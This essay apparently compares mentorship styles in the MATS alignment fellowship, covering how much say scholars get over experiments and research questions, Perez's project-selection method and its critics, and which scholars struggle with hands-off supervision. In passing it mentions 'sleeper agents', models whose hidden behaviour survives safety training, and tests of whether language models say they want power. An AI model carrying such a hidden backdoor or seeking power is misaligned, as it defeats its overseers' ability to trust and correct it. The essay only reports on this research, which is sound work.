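The Anthropic stream starts with researchers pitching projects they would like to see done. Scholars get about a week to try some of them out, then submit their preferences. In week two they receive a project, and whoever pitched it becomes their primary mentor and "the main decision-maker on key milestones". Perez was one of the possible primary mentors when MATS ran the same system in the summer. One of his scholars could therefore run every meeting without having the final say on decisions such as whether to drop the project.

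In the scheming stream, the mentor wants scholars to "fully own the project" and to treat suggestions about experiments as advice, "not orders!" A scholar there may start with an idea from the mentor's list and still have more control over the next ten weeks than a scholar in another stream who proposed their own.

The biosecurity mentor gives the scholar "wide latitude" over the topic and lets them spend the first week trying several. But the mentor's strengths are in strategy and policy, and they say they won't debug code. They meet the scholar for half an hour every Monday and Thursday and expect the scholar to do the technical work alone. This freedom helps someone who can already build things much more than someone who would get stuck in the second week.

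### What Perez looks for

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez gives rough weights to the qualities of a strong collaborator:

- 70% for getting ideas to work quickly. Speed of implementation makes up 45 points of this, and the ability to make things work makes up the other 25.
- 20% for driving the project's direction, split evenly between day-to-day choices and the larger question of which directions matter.
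- 5% for communicating clearly.
- 5% for other things, such as being a good teammate.

Choosing what to study counts for about a tenth of the total by default, and less for beginners. The weights vary with a person's role, and Perez puts more weight on execution for beginners, whose direction he often sets himself.

But the 70 percent includes a good deal of judgement. Perez expects strong collaborators to work out why something failed. He should agree with what they decided to try even if he hasn't spoken to them all week. They should also notice when they are going slowly and ask for help "quickly and shamelessly". He published these weights in 2024, before coding agents took over so much of the implementation, so the 45 points for speed are probably the most out of date.

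Some mentors, such as Arthur Conmy, a former scholar who now works at Anthropic, prefer to make more of the decisions themselves. In MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, a stream description for winter 2027, he writes that he enjoys being "pretty involved in projects". He values a sense of which next steps are right, but finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch. A fast programmer with few opinions about direction might do better with Conmy than with the hands-off mentor at Google DeepMind.

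### Why let the scholar decide?

Perez expects a good collaborator to try ideas he hadn't thought of, because they spend more time on the problem and look at more of the results. In the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, he describes his own project to test whether language models say they want power. He was sending examples to a company whose workers wrote more of them, and each round took about a week. He grew frustrated because he thought a language model should be able to write them, so he spent a weekend trying it and ended up with hundreds of working tests. Someone who heard about the project once a week might have accepted the delay as normal.

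But another of his stories suggests the opposite. As an intern at DeepMind, Perez was searching larger and larger datasets for hard questions to ask models. A colleague asked whether he had tried having a language model write them, and sent him some good ones right after their meeting. Within a week the project had changed direction, and it eventually became a paper on using one language model to find the faults of another.

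Perez knew those datasets much better than his colleague did, but that didn't help him see that he could do without them. The person closest to the results is usually the best judge of the next experiment, but they can spend weeks improving an approach that an outsider would drop. So a scholar who makes the decisions still needs to explain them regularly to someone else.

The other main argument for ownership is that people learn to make decisions by making them. Nanda advises researchers to write down why they think an experiment is the right one, and to check later whether they were right. A scholar can do this with a mentor's decisions too, but it is easy to agree with a decision after hearing the reasons for it. Nanda also thinks it is often a good lesson to pursue, once or twice, an idea that seems certain to be great and find out that it isn't.

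This matters more for scholars who go on to the extension, where they get less steering. Someone who has spent the main programme carrying out instructions isn't well prepared for that.

### Should a beginner choose the research question?

The same argument is weaker for the research question, because a scholar gets little practice at choosing one. They may choose dozens of experiments in 12 weeks and see how each turns out. If they spend all 12 weeks on one question, they see how only one choice turns out, and perhaps not until after the fellowship.

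Nanda gives another reason for caution. Researchers with good taste are often confident about a direction, but novices tend to develop this confidence well before they learn to withhold it from bad ideas. If he is right, a beginner's excitement about a question is weak evidence that the question is good. He advises beginners to "cheat" at first by taking a problem from a mentor or extending a published paper, so they can work on the skills that improve fastest, such as running and interpreting experiments.

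Perez says something similar in the interview. He likes to start from whatever seems to be working and figure out later what problem it helps with. But he thinks this probably works less well for junior researchers, unless a mentor gives them a good direction or tells them whether theirs is well motivated.

Researchers disagree about whether beginners are usually too ambitious or too cautious. In a 2023 discussion about choosing a mentor, one researcher argued that new researchers overvalue hard, ambitious projects and should be pleased when a mentor suggests an easy one that teaches them useful things and contributes a little. Another replied that new graduate students at top computer science departments are more often too cautious, though he agreed that many early MATS scholars had been too ambitious. A mentor who knows the scholar can judge which warning they need, and that judgment is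 more reliable than any general rule.

Scholars can practise choosing questions without committing the whole fellowship to one. Nanda recommends starting with throwaway projects of one to five days, then working in sprints of one or two weeks and switching to something else after each sprint unless the project is going very well. Twelve weeks of sprints could give a scholar 6 to 12 choices to learn from, though they might not have a paper at the end.

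He also suggests an exercise that takes an afternoon. The scholar writes down at least 20 ideas and privately scores each one out of ten. The mentor scores them too, and they discuss the ideas where their scores differ most. For the best few, the scholar asks what success would look like, and how surprised they would be if a month's work produced nothing interesting.

A trial period is another compromise. According to MATS, one mentor of a mathematical stream in London discusses a few projects with each scholar and gives them time to work on each before choosing. The scholar then knows what the work is like, and the mentor has already removed the worst options.

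For a first project, I expect the usual arrangement to be about right. The mentor narrows down the questions, and the scholar chooses among them and controls the experiments.

### Perez's taste and its critics

A scholar who takes a question from a mentor also takes on the mentor's view of what is worth studying, and other researchers may not share it. Perez's way of choosing projects has drawn strong criticism.

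In the interview, Perez says that he doesn't have particularly strong intuitions about alignment but knows roughly which areas other people consider important. When he has an idea in one of them, he may test it the same day with a few messages to a model. If the result looks interesting, he writes up the day's experiments and their motivation, sends the document to other researchers and uses their reactions to decide whether to go on. He also sometimes starts from a problem and looks for a way to solve it.

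A commenter under the interview called this "a recipe for very mediocre projects". The commenter argued that researchers who pick what is quick and easy and listen to what everyone is talking about will publish papers and get attention, but that someone else would probably have done much the same work anyway. They advised others not to copy Perez in this respect.

Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He thought some existing research agendas were fairly promising and had too few people working on them, so a fast team might double the amount of good work on one. He said someone who thinks the existing agendas are poor, or already crowded, should use a different method. He suspected the real disagreement was about whether alignment research is more short of ideas or of people to carry them out.

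His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which side is right about alignment research. He also gives an example where quick experiments weren't enough. His team worked on "sleeper agents", which are models with hidden behaviour that survives safety training. Before they started, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what kind of model would be worth building, a question no experiment could have answered.

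The dispute gives scholars a reason to examine a mentor's research closely before applying. Nanda warns that many mentors aren't great researchers and may have poor taste. MATS lets people apply to as many streams as they like within the tracks they advance in, so choosing a stream may be the biggest decision a beginner makes about the research question.

### Who does badly with this style?

One scholar in the summer 2023 cohort saw people struggle at the start because they were waiting for direction from a mentor who wanted them to find their own. Others were given a ready-made project when they would have liked more say. Mentors varied in how clearly they had explained what they wanted. The same scholar recommended asking a mentor's former scholars specific questions before accepting a place, which seems sensible because "independent" can mean very different things.

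People who need structure may struggle even if they know what to expect. MATS is a poor fit for anyone who mainly wants structured coursework. Nanda says the online phase of his programme "works great for some, poorly for others", because he is one person with more than 30 participants, and they have to decide for themselves how to spend their time. He also reports past scholars' feedback that he expects people to work independently and can be fairly blunt.

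Such a person might prefer the Google DeepMind stream on monitoring, where the mentor divides the programme into short sprints with regular deadlines. Scholars there can't pursue their own idea, but they always know what is due next and have one or two teammates.

Nanda also warns that participants in the online phase may find it very stressful to know their chances of reaching the main programme, though they are generally kind to each other. That stress comes from his competitive selection process, and a mentor could adopt his meetings without that process.

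Scholars who hesitate to ask for help probably have the most to lose. Perez finds that people book too few calls. He promises to tell them if they book too many, which has "basically never happened". When people don't tell him what is wrong, he puts a lot of effort into guessing whether they are happy and where they are stuck, often without success. Seven current and former MATS mentors, interviewed about the 2022 cohorts, said that many scholars wasted time trying to solve everything alone, while the most promising ones found other scholars or researchers who could help.

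Even if a mentor keeps an open calendar, a nervous scholar still has to decide that their problem is worth a busy person's time. Conmy often schedules extra meetings himself to see how his scholars are doing, so they don't have to make that decision. A mentor who likes Perez's norms could easily add this practice.

It is easier to hide a problem from a mentor who is far away. The scholar from summer 2023 had a mentor on another continent, who couldn't look into the office and see that the team was stuck. The team later wished they had treated their mentor more as a collaborator and less as "a boss we needed to send reports to". Daily updates could make this worse if scholars write them mainly to look productive.

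Perez estimates that a first-time researcher who works 20 hours a week on a project makes almost no progress, because keeping up with the code, meetings and reading takes all of that time. At 30 hours, about 10 are left for progress. These figures are guesses, but anyone who makes a project's decisions has to keep up with the whole project, however few hours they work. MATS occasionally lets exceptionally strong candidates work part-time, at 20 hours a week, and these scholars may need a narrower role.

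### Closer supervision

Turner's Team Shard offers more contact, though descriptions of the amount vary. Before the January 2026 application deadline, Turner and his co-mentor, Alex Cloud, wrote in *Team Shard* that each of them met every scholar for about 45 minutes a week. In a later version, they promised a weekly meeting with Turner, an in-person team lunch and "sporadic" meetings with Cloud. MATS's undated *Team Shard* page advertises more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week.

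Scholars still make some of the decisions, even with the extra contact. According to Team Shard's description for autumn 2026, scholars should "mostly figure things out on their own outside of meetings". In winter 2026, the mentors explicitly encouraged scholars to pursue their own ideas. The scholar who wrote about the stream that winter spent about five of the 12 weeks exploring ideas and running small tests before settling on a project. In most other streams, as far as the scholar could tell, this stage lasted two weeks at most.

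So Team Shard's scholars may have more say over the research question than many people with less supervision. Frequent conversations probably make this less risky, since the mentors can reject a poor idea before it takes up the whole fellowship. Some days are still wasted. The same scholar sometimes learned at the Thursday meeting that an experiment had been doomed from the start, and found this "a little soul-crushing" as well as educational.

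One former member of the stream says Turner's calm made it feel low-risk to have lots of ideas and change direction often, and another says Cloud taught them to design and run experiments efficiently. Turner and Cloud chose these testimonials to attract applicants, so the testimonials are better evidence of what satisfied scholars valued than of the typical scholar's experience.

The Alignment Research Center supervises its scholars more closely in another way. They work in its Berkeley offices and commonly spend two or three hours a week with a mentor. They also spend about a quarter of their time, or 10 hours in a 40-hour week, working with other researchers or learning about their research. Mentor and scholar choose a project together, based on the center's goals and the scholar's preferences, and most scholars work on several projects during their stay.

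This description comes from the center itself, which is recruiting people with strong mathematics for a single research programme. Its approach would also take up much more time for a mentor with many scholars. If Nanda met with each of his eight scholars individually for two and a half hours every week, he would spend 20 hours in meetings instead of six.
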